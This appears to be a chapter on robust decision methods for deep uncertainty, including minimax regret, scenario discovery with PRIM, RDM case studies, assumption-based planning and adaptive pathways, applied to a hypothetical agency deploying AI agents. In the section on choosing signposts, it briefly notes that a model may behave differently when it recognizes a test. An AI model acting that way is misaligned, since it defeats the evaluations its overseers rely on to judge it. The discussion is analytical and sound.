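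McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison because, they argue, a measure built around one expected future tests robustness only near that future, which makes it unsuitable for deep uncertainty. They also object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. A harsher critique, *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), disputes its novelty and calls it a simple case of Wald's maximin, since the analyst is still checking the worst future within each distance. That description of the mathematics is fair, but the measure can still be useful. For example, a hospital that trusts its estimate of an agent's error rate may want to know how far off the estimate could be before patients suffer.

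### Keeping good options open

All the rules so far treat the decision as a single choice. Jonathan Rosenhead's measure applies when the agency is choosing only a first step and will make more decisions later. As Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines it, the robustness of a first step is the share of acceptable end states that it leaves open:

robustness of step i = n(Sᵢ) / n(S)

Here S is the set of acceptable options at the end of the planning period, Sᵢ is the part of that set still available after step i, and n is the number of options in each set.

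Suppose the agency could accept five arrangements in 2030: full automation by supplier A, full automation by supplier B, agents that approve claims while caseworkers handle refusals, caseworkers who use agents for drafting, and caseworkers alone. Full deployment would dismiss the caseworkers, so it leaves only the two fully automated arrangements and scores 0.4. Waiting leaves too little time for full automation by either supplier, so three arrangements remain and it scores 0.6. Staged deployment rules out only the last arrangement, because some caseworkers will have left, and scores 0.8.

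The measure directly rewards flexibility, but its scores depend on how the agency lists its options. With ten possible suppliers instead of two, there would be 13 acceptable arrangements. Full deployment would keep ten of them and score 0.77, while waiting would keep three and score 0.23. Waiting would fall from second place to last only because the agency listed suppliers in more detail than ways of using caseworkers. The count also treats a barely acceptable arrangement as equal to an excellent one. Planners who want to compare whole sequences of decisions need methods for designing strategies that change over time.

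### An unsigned contract that changes the choice

Minimax regret has an odd weakness in that adding a new option can change the regret of the existing ones. Suppose a supplier offers the agency a long contract for today's model at a deep discount. The contract is worth 110 points if progress plateaus, because the agency pays little for a model that remains nearly as good as any other, but only 10 points in the other scenarios. The offer raises the best available payoff in the plateau scenario from 70 to 110, which adds 40 points to every other strategy's regret there.

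| Regret with the contract on offer | Reliable and secure | Misuse grows | Hidden failure at scale | Progress plateaus | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 0 | 5 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Deploy in stages | 30 | 0 | 5 | 65 | 65 |
| Wait | 55 | 10 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Sign the long contract | 90 | 45 | 35 | 0 | 90 |

The agency now switches from staged to full deployment. It doesn't sign the contract, which has the largest maximum regret of all the options, but the offer has still changed its decision. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option the agency would not choose should not affect its choice among the others.

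Equal weights, maximin, robust satisficing and the Hurwicz rule don't have this problem, because the agency scores each strategy from its own row of the table. But the Hurwicz rule has a different problem here. If α is the weight on the best case, the contract scores 10 + 100α, always 10 points more than full deployment, even though the contract is far worse in two of the four scenarios. An agency with α above 3/7 would sign the contract.

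Interested parties can exploit the dependence on unchosen options. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a strategy is the sole best in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitably designed option. Each of the agency's three strategies meets this condition. The supplier's contract makes full deployment the minimax regret choice. A union that prefers waiting could instead propose a standby workforce worth 100 points after a hidden failure and nothing otherwise. If that proposal replaced the supplier's contract, maximum regret would be 100 for full deployment, 60 for stages and 55 for waiting, so the agency would wait and would not hire the standby workforce.

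Real planners face this risk. Anderson and Zachary note that the UK's National Grid used minimax regret in its annual process for deciding which network projects to start. In one of their invented examples, a planner considers projects X, Y and Z and starts only Y. If Z is unavailable, the planner starts both X and Y, even though Z was never going to be built. A firm that owns X would therefore have good reason to care whether a rival submits Z.

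The rule can also produce circular preferences when planners compare two options at a time. Stages beat full deployment, with a maximum regret of 30 against 40. Full deployment beats the contract, 40 against 90, and the contract beats stages, 60 against 65. An agency that eliminated options in pairs could therefore end up with any of the three options, depending on the order of the comparisons.

Theorists have known since Savage's time that choices based on regret can depend on options that are not chosen. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player is indifferent among three actions but prefers one of the remaining two once the third is removed. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the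 regrets and respects independence from unchosen options is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. Planners who want to use regret must therefore either accept some dependence on unchosen options or reintroduce probabilities.

### How defenders answer

Defenders of minimax regret reply that the unchosen contract is relevant. If progress plateaus, an agency that turned down 110 points will have missed more than an agency that could never have had them. Dominitz and Manski find it appealing that maximum regret measures how far a strategy could fall short of the best available choice, and that choice depends on the list of options. A planner who chooses once, from one list, may also see no reason to care what the rule would recommend from a different list.

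A more formal answer replaces independence with a weaker condition. Jörg Stoye's axioms for minimax regret, as Anderson and Zachary describe them, include a condition for new options that are never strictly the best. In every scenario, at least one existing option is as good or better, though it may be a different one each time. Adding such an option cannot change the decision unless planners choose it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition, called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under this condition, nobody can move the agency from one existing option to another by proposing an option that is never strictly the best. Proposing the long contract can still do this, because it is the best option if progress plateaus.

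This answer is convincing when the options are genuine, but less so when people with a stake in the result help list them. A public agency could require proof that every option is feasible and repeat the analysis, removing the unchosen options one at a time. If removing an option changes the decision, officials would know to examine that option more closely.

Planners could also measure regret against the median payoff in each scenario instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary find that their result about manipulation does not hold for median regret. Using median regret with the agency's original table, planners would choose to deploy in stages. After the supplier adds the contract, deploying in stages ties with waiting, and full deployment still does worse than both. The contract still affects the comparison, but less than it does under ordinary regret.

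### A few scenarios can decide everything

Another weakness of maximin and minimax regret is that most of the scenarios may not affect the decision. Suppose the agency could automate any share x of its claims, with payoffs changing linearly from waiting (x = 0) to full deployment (x = 1). Regret is 55(1 − x) in the reliable scenario and 45x in the hidden failure scenario. The two are equal at x = 0.55, so under minimax regret the agency would automate 55% of claims. Regret in the other two scenarios is smaller at that point, so officials could revise those scenarios considerably without changing the result.

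Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that when planners choose n quantities that can vary continuously, and the costs meet fairly mild conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. Planners who adopt these rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of two or three extreme scenarios. Biases in how builders select scenarios therefore matter more under a worst-case rule than under an average.

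A strategy's robustness also depends on whether planners consider decisions together. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, there are two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario if it is built and 4 in the other if it isn't. If two departments each controlled one project and minimized their own worst cost, both would build. A single department in charge of both projects would build only one, because its worst total cost would then be 4, compared with 6 for building both and 8 for building neither. Building one is a sensible hedge, but separate departments can't adopt it unless they coordinate.

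### How often do the measures disagree?

The table was designed to separate the rules, so it shows only that they can disagree. Studies of water systems give some idea of how often they do. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared methods on urban water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina, including two measures based on regret and two based on satisficing. The regret measures tended to agree with each other, according to McPhail and colleagues, but the choice of measure could significantly change which plan came out best. Herman and colleagues recommended satisficing with several standards at once, which planners should work out carefully with the people affected. The benefits agency might, for example, set separate standards for speed, wrongful payments and wrongful refusals.

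McPhail and colleagues tested more robustness measures on three cases: water supply in Adelaide, with 72 plans and 125 scenarios; the operation of Lake Como in Italy, with 19 plans and 28 scenarios; and flood protection on the Waas, a fictional river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 scenarios. For ten measures, which did not include satisficing, they calculated how often each pair of measures ranked two plans in the same order.

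| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Hurwicz and minimax regret | 93% | 98% | 89% | 100% | 87% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and best case only | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

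Most of the familiar rules agreed most of the time. The main exception was maximin in Adelaide. Many of the plans had a reliability of 0% in the worst scenario, which means that supply fell short of demand every year. Maximin therefore ranked these plans as equal, while other measures could still separate them. The low agreement percentages come largely from these ties rather than from opposite rankings. People planning for AI risks could easily run into the same problem, because maximin can't help them choose between strategies that all end in catastrophe in the worst scenario.

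McPhail and colleagues explain the other disagreements by breaking each measure into three parts: what it measures (payoff, regret, or whether a strategy meets a standard), which scenarios it uses, and how it combines them. The method of combining mattered most. A measure of "peakedness", which describes the shape of a plan's results, not their level, agreed with equal weights on only 9% of pairs in Adelaide and at most 47% elsewhere. The choice of scenarios mattered most for maximin and the best-case rule, since they use opposite ends of the range.

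How closely two measures agree also depends on the case, and can differ between goals even for the same lake and plans. One measure in the study adds up how far a plan's poorer results fall below its own median. At Lake Como, it agreed with minimax regret on 97% of pairs of plans for flooding but only 6% for irrigation. Climate projections there consistently show less water in summer, but the scenarios differ in timing, which skews the irrigation results towards the bad end.

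These figures are somewhat reassuring, but the choice of rule could still matter. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so 95% agreement leaves about 128 pairs whose order depends on the rule, and the best plan could be in one of them. All the cases also concern water, where engineers have tested models of the physical system. In the agency's table, equal weights and maximin rank the three strategies in opposite orders because full deployment has both the best result and the worst.

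*How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) compares five robustness measures on European energy policy and advises analysts to use several. It finds that reporting the average result and the spread around it separately is especially helpful. Doing so would show the agency that staged deployment has an average payoff 2.5 points lower than full deployment, but a range of 30 points instead of 100. Officials could then debate whether the narrower range is worth 2.5 points, which is an easier question to put to a finance ministry or a disability charity than what value α should take.

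## How can a computer search for robust strategies?

The benefits agency's payoff tables had three or four scenarios, which its officials wrote by hand. With a computer model, analysts can calculate payoffs for thousands of futures and then search the results for the conditions that make a strategy fail. Water planners have done this for years. It is harder for AI because nobody has a trustworthy model of most of the harms that worry people.

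### Models that cannot predict

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a naval task force on a voyage of about two months. Some RAND analysts who distrusted the organization's combat simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the war before the ships arrived. The colleagues declined, saying that the models existed to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody could trust the models' predictions.

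In 1993 Steven Bankes summed up this debate by distinguishing two uses of a model. A consolidative model gathers the known facts about a system, and analysts can use it as a stand-in for that system once they have validated it. With an exploratory model, analysts work out what would follow from different sets of assumptions, without treating any set as the right one. They use exploratory models when they lack data, when theories compete, or when no evidence could settle what will happen.

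*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a model of this kind, about developers racing to build powerful AI. It relies on modelling because there was not yet enough data on such a race. In the model, developers who follow safety procedures bear a cost. Those who ignore the procedures avoid this cost and move faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how such a model can be useful without predicting anything. Suppose a safe developer earns 1 unit a year and spends 0.1 on precautions. An unsafe developer earns s units but has a probability p of losing them all. On average, cutting corners pays if

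(1 − p) · s > 0.9

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, it is worthwhile for the developer whenever the risk of disaster is below 40%. If it makes the developer three times as fast, it is worthwhile up to a risk of 70%. If a regulator fines every unsafe developer 0.3 units, whether or not disaster strikes, these limits fall to 20% and 60%. The fine halves the risk a developer will accept when corner-cutting saves little time, but has much less effect when it saves a lot.

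Nobody knows s or p for real AI companies, so the regulator cannot use this model to forecast their behaviour. But the regulator does learn that, before it sets the fine, it should find out how much time companies save by skipping tests.

### The steps of Robust Decision Making

RDM turns this kind of exploration into a procedure. First, the people involved in a decision list four things. The entries below are for the benefits agency.

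| What they list | Benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties the agency cannot control | Share of claims with forged evidence; weeks needed to notice a new forgery method; share of former caseworkers who would return; growth in caseload |
| Strategies it could adopt | Deploy fully; deploy in stages; wait |
| Relationships that link these to results | How many forgeries get past the agents; how fast a backlog grows; how fast caseworkers clear it |
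| Measures of success | Wrongful payments; wrongful refusals; days to a decision |

The relationships become a computer model. For each uncertainty, the participants agree on a range instead of a best estimate. This is usually easier because an optimist and a pessimist can both accept a range that includes their estimates.

The computer then draws a sample of futures from those ranges. It cannot try every combination, because ten factors with ten values each would give ten billion. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes the most common solution, Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 1,000 futures, for example, analysts divide each factor's range into 1,000 equal intervals and place exactly one future in each interval. The sample therefore tests 1,000 different values of every factor, however many factors there are. It can still miss a rare combination. If a strategy fails only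 when five factors are all in the top tenth of their ranges, it fails in one of every 100,000 possible futures, and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no failures.

Next, the computer runs every strategy in every future. With three strategies and 1,000 futures, the agency would have 3,000 results. Analysts use a minimum standard or a limit on regret to mark each result as a success or a failure. They then look for the conditions that the failures share. The participants change the strategy to deal with those conditions and run the model again.

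Analysts can also use a computer to search for futures that would overturn their conclusions. One early RDM study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology across 1,611 futures, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. A combination of the two policies did best in most conditions, but the analysts had looked closely at only six of the inputs. They used a search algorithm to look through the other 24 for a future that would change their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

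### Finding what the failures have in common

Suppose the agency tests full deployment in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200. A list of 200 failures, each with its own values for four factors, would be of little use to an official. Scenario discovery reduces such a list to a short description.

Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It tries cutting a thin slice, such as 5% of the runs, from the top or the bottom of each factor's range. It then makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.

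With four factors, the agency has eight possible first cuts of 50 runs each. If the 50 runs with the least forgery include no failures, removing them leaves 200 failures in 950 runs, or 21.1%. If the 50 runs with the most forgery include 30 failures, removing them leaves 170 in 950, or 17.9%. PRIM would therefore remove the runs with the least forgery and then look for the next cut. The method is called "patient" because it makes small cuts, which limits the damage from any bad one. PRIM can also add runs back at the end, in case it cut too far.

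Analysts judge a box by two measures:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all runs in the box

*REDS* (2019), a paper on scenario discovery, notes that these are the same as recall and precision, the standard measures of a classifier. The invented figures below show the agency's box as it shrinks. Forgery ranged from 0 to 20% of claims, detection time from 0 to 30 weeks, and the share of former caseworkers who would return from 0 to 80%.

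| Limits on the box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Forgery above 8% | 600 | 190 | 95% | 32% |
| Also, detection takes over 14 weeks | 320 | 175 | 88% | 55% |
| Also, fewer than 45% of caseworkers would return | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Forgery limit raised to 14% | 90 | 84 | 42% | 93% |

PRIM would need about 33 cuts of 5% to reach the box of 180 runs. That box contains 150 of the 200 failures, so its coverage is 75%. Its density is 83%, because 150 of its 180 runs are failures. Halving the box would raise the density to 93% but leave out more than half of the failures. Analysts have to choose where to stop, and they usually want few limits so that people can remember them.

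If the agency stopped at 180 runs, it could describe the danger in one sentence: full deployment usually fails if forgery is common, the agency is slow to notice new methods, and few former caseworkers would return. The box has no limit on caseload growth, so officials can guard against this danger without forecasting the caseload. To explain the remaining 50 failures, analysts would repeat the search on the other 820 runs. They might find a second box, in which a surge of claims overwhelms the agency.

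A density of 83% means that 83% of the sampled futures in the box were failures, not that the agency has an 83% chance of failing. The percentages depend on the ranges that officials chose. If they had let forgery range up to 40% of claims instead of 20%, four-fifths of the futures would have exceeded the 8% limit instead of three-fifths, with no change in the real world.

A box can also fit the region of failure badly. For example, the damage from forgery may depend on the share of forged claims multiplied by the weeks they go unnoticed, in which case a very high share would do as much harm in three weeks as a moderate one in 20. The region would then have a curved edge, which a box with straight sides can only approximate. Analysts can often solve this by adding the product as a separate factor.

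Slow simulations pose another problem. If one run takes an hour, 1,000 runs take about six weeks on one machine. *REDS* trains a machine-learning model to imitate the simulation, then uses that model to label many more futures before running PRIM. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* proposes using the box PRIM finds to choose which futures to simulate next. Both approaches save computing time, but an imitation trained on few failures may get the rarest ones wrong, and those may matter most.

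### What a water agency did with its failures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, the Southern California agency whose plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures, shows how the cycle ends. It had planned to increase its groundwater use by 75% and its recycled water use by 600%. It counted a future as a failure if the plan and any shortages together cost at least 20% more than the best estimate.

After finding what the failures had in common, RAND used the same model to compare the plan with six alternatives. In one, the agency would take the same early actions but check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set limit, and act if it had. According to Lempert and colleagues, this change alone cut the number of failures to about 30. Adopting every proposed improvement would have prevented almost all the failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry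 out. The agency chose a plan in between that kept the regular checks, expanded recycling, and stored more surplus water for dry years. This plan left 25 failures.

RAND had no better cost data, so it ranked the plans by difficulty, and the choice still depended on the managers' judgement. The drop from 120 failures to 25 also comes from the model, not from records of what happened in California. The clearest benefit was political. Lempert and colleagues report that the agency won support for the plan even from people who doubted climate change.

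### A whole river basin

The US Bureau of Reclamation applied RDM to a much larger system, the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven states. RAND tried the method in a pilot study, and the Bureau then adopted it for the main study, which it published with the states in 2012.

The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating assumptions, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical and prehistoric climate records, and others from climate models. The analysts used the Bureau's existing planning model, which included 12 reservoirs, to simulate the river month by month to 2060 in each future. One of the main goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

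Scenario discovery traced the failures in the lower basin to two conditions occurring together: a long-term average river flow below 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) The historical record already contained such conditions. In the climate projections, all at least 2°F warmer, the danger appeared whenever precipitation was below 105% of the historical average, so slightly more rain than in the past would not protect the basin from the effects of heat.

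The study then tested four packages of measures, such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. Each package added measures only as reservoir levels or river flows dropped.

| Package | What it contained | Result when supply declined |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Measures chosen to secure supply | Among the fewest years with a critically low Lake Mead |
| Environment | Measures chosen to protect the river | More low years, at $4.75–5.25 billion a year |
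| Inclusive | Everything in either of the above | Among the fewest low years, at up to $7.5 billion a year |
| Common | Only measures found in both | Lower costs, but less protection |

No package was best on both counts. The Bureau and the states went ahead with low-regret measures from the packages without having to settle their other disagreements. A follow-up analysis found many plausible futures in which none of the packages would be enough, so the search needed to include more strategies. If managers thought there was about a 30% chance of a severe decline in supply, they would probably need more drastic changes, such as new water markets.

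### Applying the method to AI

The best example in AI policy is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report that used RDM to examine thousands of futures for automation policy. Its economic model distinguishes "horizontal" automation, which displaces human labour, from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that are already automated. Governments might want to treat the two differently, because only horizontal automation displaces workers. The study examines how policy can sustain growth while limiting wealth inequality, so it does not address cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

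*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) comes close to the same approach. It reports 500 simulations with varied assumptions, in which more automation generally went with a smaller share of income for workers. Wages could rise or fall, depending on the assumptions. But the simulations stayed close to a baseline, and the paper analyses only those that settled into a steady state, which makes sense for a study of the long run. An RDM analyst would also want to see the discarded runs, because an economy that never settles down may be the future that a labour ministry most needs to plan for. Some of those runs, however, may have failed for purely numerical reasons.

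Another candidate is *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in computing power to automation and growth. In its basic version, an imaginary planner knows in advance how much work AI will be able to automate. In an optional extension, the planner is unsure and learns over time, which can make it invest more cautiously. Users still have to specify the planner's beliefs. For an RDM study, analysts would vary those beliefs as well and would have to add the policies they wanted to compare.

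*tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a 2026 project proposal, sets out a more ambitious plan to build a model that can generate tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks working on AI policy could adapt the model and use it to test their proposals. One example is a Chinese move against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes advanced chips. The proposal lists three forms the move could take and four things that could happen to the factories, which makes 12 combinations. It adds questions about American chip stockpiles, Dutch export controls, and which country is ahead in AI.

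The author had not seen anyone do computational exploratory modelling for AI governance. Sytsma's study is an exception, but it covers economic policy, and nobody seems to have done this for catastrophic risks. The author also acknowledges that a shared model could be dangerous, because think tanks that would otherwise have made different mistakes might all make the same one, and AI companies could use a public copy to anticipate the think tanks' next moves. The author worries less about programming errors, because policy experts would probably notice a disastrous recommendation. This seems too optimistic, because the method is most useful when it produces results that experts did not expect, and those are hard to tell apart from errors.

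For a government that is considering licences for developers of the most advanced AI, a full study would need the following.

| Ingredient | Example | Is it available? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties with ranges | Speed of AI progress; time until open models catch up | Yes, though forecasts differ by decades |
| Strategies | Licences; compulsory incident reports; limits on computing power | Yes |
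| Relationships | How a licence changes testing, and how testing changes the number of serious incidents | Mostly guesswork |
| Measures of success | Deaths; financial losses; benefits delayed | Yes, but people weigh them differently |

The cost of building a model has also put RDM out of reach for many organizations. According to the proposal, language models should make the programming cheaper, which would make meetings with decision-makers a larger share of the cost. In those meetings, participants would have to agree on the ranges and on what counts as a failure.

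### No validated model of harm

The main objection to using RDM for AI risk is that these relationships are missing. Water planners know a great deal about how reservoirs fill and empty, and they can check their models against past flows. In the early study of carbon taxes, the analysts kept only futures in which the model reproduced the growth and energy use of the previous 50 years, and the projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten. AI modellers have no comparable record of catastrophes or of the policies that prevented them.

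Without such a record, thousands of runs may only vary the numbers within one person's theory. In the racing model, the unsafe developer loses its own gains in a disaster. Analysts could sample every speed and risk without finding a future in which the public is harmed, because the model doesn't include the public. Sarma and colleagues similarly criticize models that forecast AI progress, which already influence investment even though nobody has independently validated them. They want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions and to compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in.

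Researchers have started to test simulated AI policy against real cases. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, which draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. It gives language models only evidence from before a decision, then scores their forecasts of whether the policy passed, which actors mattered, and whether its effects were good or bad for them. Splitting the reasoning among role-played actors gave worse forecasts than considering everything together, which is a reason for caution about simulations built from artificial companies and regulators. PolicyCast also cannot supply the missing link to harm. Some of its reference answers are official outcomes, but others are assessments that a language model extracted from expert analyses, and these record opinions of a law rather than the number of accidents it prevented.

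Defenders reply that RDM was designed for models that people dispute. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that simulating AI rules is valuable for "revealing unintended consequences", not for prediction. In RAND's terrorism insurance study, the two uncertain factors that mattered most were the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. Members of Congress could then argue about those two. Officials who refuse to use a contested model still rely on assumptions about how a licence would affect developers, but nobody else can inspect those assumptions because they aren't written down.

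The defence is sound when a simulation shows a way for a licensing scheme to fail, because officials can examine that chain of events on its merits even if the rest of the model is poor. It doesn't hold for a finding that the scheme succeeds in 98% of futures, because officials learn very little from that unless the model includes the dangers that matter. Insurance analysts knew what an attack would do to buildings and who might pay for the damage, and were mainly unsure about amounts. With AI, people also disagree about which causes to include.

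*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) emphasizes "model pluralism", which means using several models instead of one. For the licensing decision, one team could build a model in which licences make developers test more, and another could build one in which licences drive developers abroad. If the scheme failed in both models whenever open models caught up within six months, officials would have good reason to worry about open models, whichever theory they preferred. If the two models disagreed, officials would know which question to study next. If nobody can write even rival models, experts can rate each strategy directly, but then there is no model for a computer to search.

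The benefits agency has an easier task than a government facing catastrophic risks, because it can check its model piece by piece. A pilot would show how many forgeries get past the agents, and a practice recall would show how many former caseworkers are willing to return.

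## How can a plan be made to change with events?

So far the benefits agency has compared strategies that it would choose once and then keep. It could also deploy the agents in stages, watch a few indicators, and agree in advance to expand if the agents prove reliable and to withdraw if they don't. The table below adds this plan, with invented payoffs, to the earlier deployment table.

| Strategy | Reliable and secure | Misuse grows | Hidden failure at scale | Progress plateaus | Maximum regret |
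|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 100 | 50 | 0 | 70 | 45 |
| Deploy in stages | 70 | 55 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Wait | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Start in stages, then expand or withdraw on a signal | 90 | 55 | 42 | 60 | 10 |

The adaptive plan falls 10 points short of the best strategy in the reliable future, because the agency expands later than it could have, and 10 points short if progress plateaus. Its maximum regret is therefore 10, compared with 30 for plain staged deployment. It doesn't beat the best of the other three strategies in any future, so adding it leaves their regrets unchanged.

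These gains depend on the monitoring detecting hidden failures. If it misses one, officials will assume the deployment is working and expand it, and the agents will repeat their mistake on many more claims. If the payoff in that scenario then falls from 42 to 10, maximum regret rises to 35, and the agency would do better with plain staged deployment.

If monitoring catches a hidden failure with probability q, the average payoff in that scenario is 42q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 32q. q must be about 94% to match the 40 points that staged deployment earns there. But an official willing to weigh that scenario against gains in the others could accept a much lower q, because the average regret stays below 30 once q passes 16%. False alarms also matter, because if one led the agency to withdraw reliable agents and the payoff fell below 70, maximum regret would again exceed 30.

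### Deciding what to watch

Planners can find their indicators by examining a plan's assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed while helping the US Army think about its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, a period too uncertain for extrapolating trends. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan, then pick out those that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period and whose failure would require a significant change to the plan.

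For each of these assumptions, planners define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the difference with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour in advance to borrow theirs is a hedging action.

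The benefits agency might produce a list like this one.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' mistakes are scattered | Several overturned refusals have the same cause | Have a second, different model check a sample of claims | Prepare to reopen a whole batch of decisions at once |
| Former caseworkers would return | Share who turn up for a practice recall | Pay them a retainer | Train staff from other departments |
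| Courts accept machine refusals | A higher court agrees to hear an appeal | Record readable grounds for every refusal | Draft a procedure in which caseworkers sign refusals |

The most dangerous assumptions are often those that nobody has written down. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that all its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. He was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished that work. An outsider can often spot missing assumptions by reading a list of the ones the planners did notice.

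Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. Fraudsters could keep their forgeries below the level that would alarm the benefits agency until its caseworkers had left. AI developers face an unusual version of this problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

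### Actions with a sell-by date

Assumption-based planning protects one plan, whereas dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method from Dutch water management, maps several sequences of actions. The method, set out in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), starts from the idea that every action has a tipping point, the conditions beyond which it no longer meets the plan's goal. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date", and it differs from one scenario to another.

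Planners first define success in measurable terms. They estimate how long each action would achieve it across many scenarios, then link the actions into pathways. Each new action begins at the previous one's tipping point, when that action is no longer enough. The result resembles a metro map, with actions as lines, tipping points as terminal stations, and transfer stations where planners can switch to another action. In Haasnoot and colleagues' example, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and there are four possible actions.

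| Action taken after year 4 | How long it meets the targets | What remains open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A or D | At least 100 years in every scenario | No change needed |
| B | About five years | A, C or D |
| C | At least 100 years, except in scenario X | A, B or D, if scenario X arrives |

The map contains nine pathways, and a separate scorecard compares their costs and side effects. A planner who chose C would be betting that scenario X would not happen, but would know in advance what to switch to if it did. B might be worth choosing if it is cheap and better information would be available in five years.

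Haasnoot and colleagues say a tipping point's date only has to be "roughly right", such as 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Planners can then work backwards from the earliest date, year 40. If the next action takes 15 years to prepare, preparation must begin by year 25.

Triggers therefore need to allow for the time a response takes. In an earlier example, the benefits agency decided that caseworkers would resume handling refusals once claimants overturned more than 10% of them on appeal. If 10% is the most the agency can tolerate and retraining caseworkers takes nine months, this trigger comes nine months too late. The agency needs a lower trigger for starting the training, or an earlier signpost, such as disagreement between two models on the same claims.

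Haasnoot and colleagues add three kinds of prepared response to keep a pathway on course. A corrective action adjusts the plan, a defensive action protects it without changing it, and a capitalizing action takes advantage of good news, which is easy to neglect when planning for safety. In the reliable future, the agency gains 20 points over staged deployment entirely because a rule lets it expand.

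### The Dutch flood programme

Haasnoot and colleagues tested the method on the lower Rhine delta, with many simplifications. They estimated that the existing water plan would suffice for about 30 years and that improvements could add about ten more. After that, the government would face a choice about the IJsselmeer, a large dammed lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. It could let the lake rise with the sea, so that it still drains by gravity, or keep it at its current level and install large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out storing more fresh water by raising the lake.

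The national Delta Programme has since taken the same approach. *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), a letter to parliament from the infrastructure minister, summarizes six years of research into how far the sea could rise before present defences stop working. The researchers tested fixed rises of 0.5 to 5 metres, regardless of when they might occur. They chose this method in 2019 because climate scenarios change regularly, and a new scenario changes when a tipping point is reached but not the sea level at which it occurs.

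| Sea-level rise | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Drainage at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam, comes to depend entirely on pumps |
| 0.6 m | Storm surge barriers have to close more often |
| 0.8–1.0 m | Drainage at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that encloses the IJsselmeer, comes to depend entirely on pumps |
| At least 3 m | The present approach to flood protection is still technically feasible |

People planning for AI could copy this approach directly. A government could ask how much automation of research its current rules can handle, and leave forecasters to debate whether that automation will come in 2027 or 2035.

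The Dutch programme also has a Signal Group, with experts from six public and research bodies, that monitors eight indicators and reports every year, according to the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management*. The strategy gets a full review every six years. One of the group's signals, that sea level rise might be accelerating, led to the research on tipping points.

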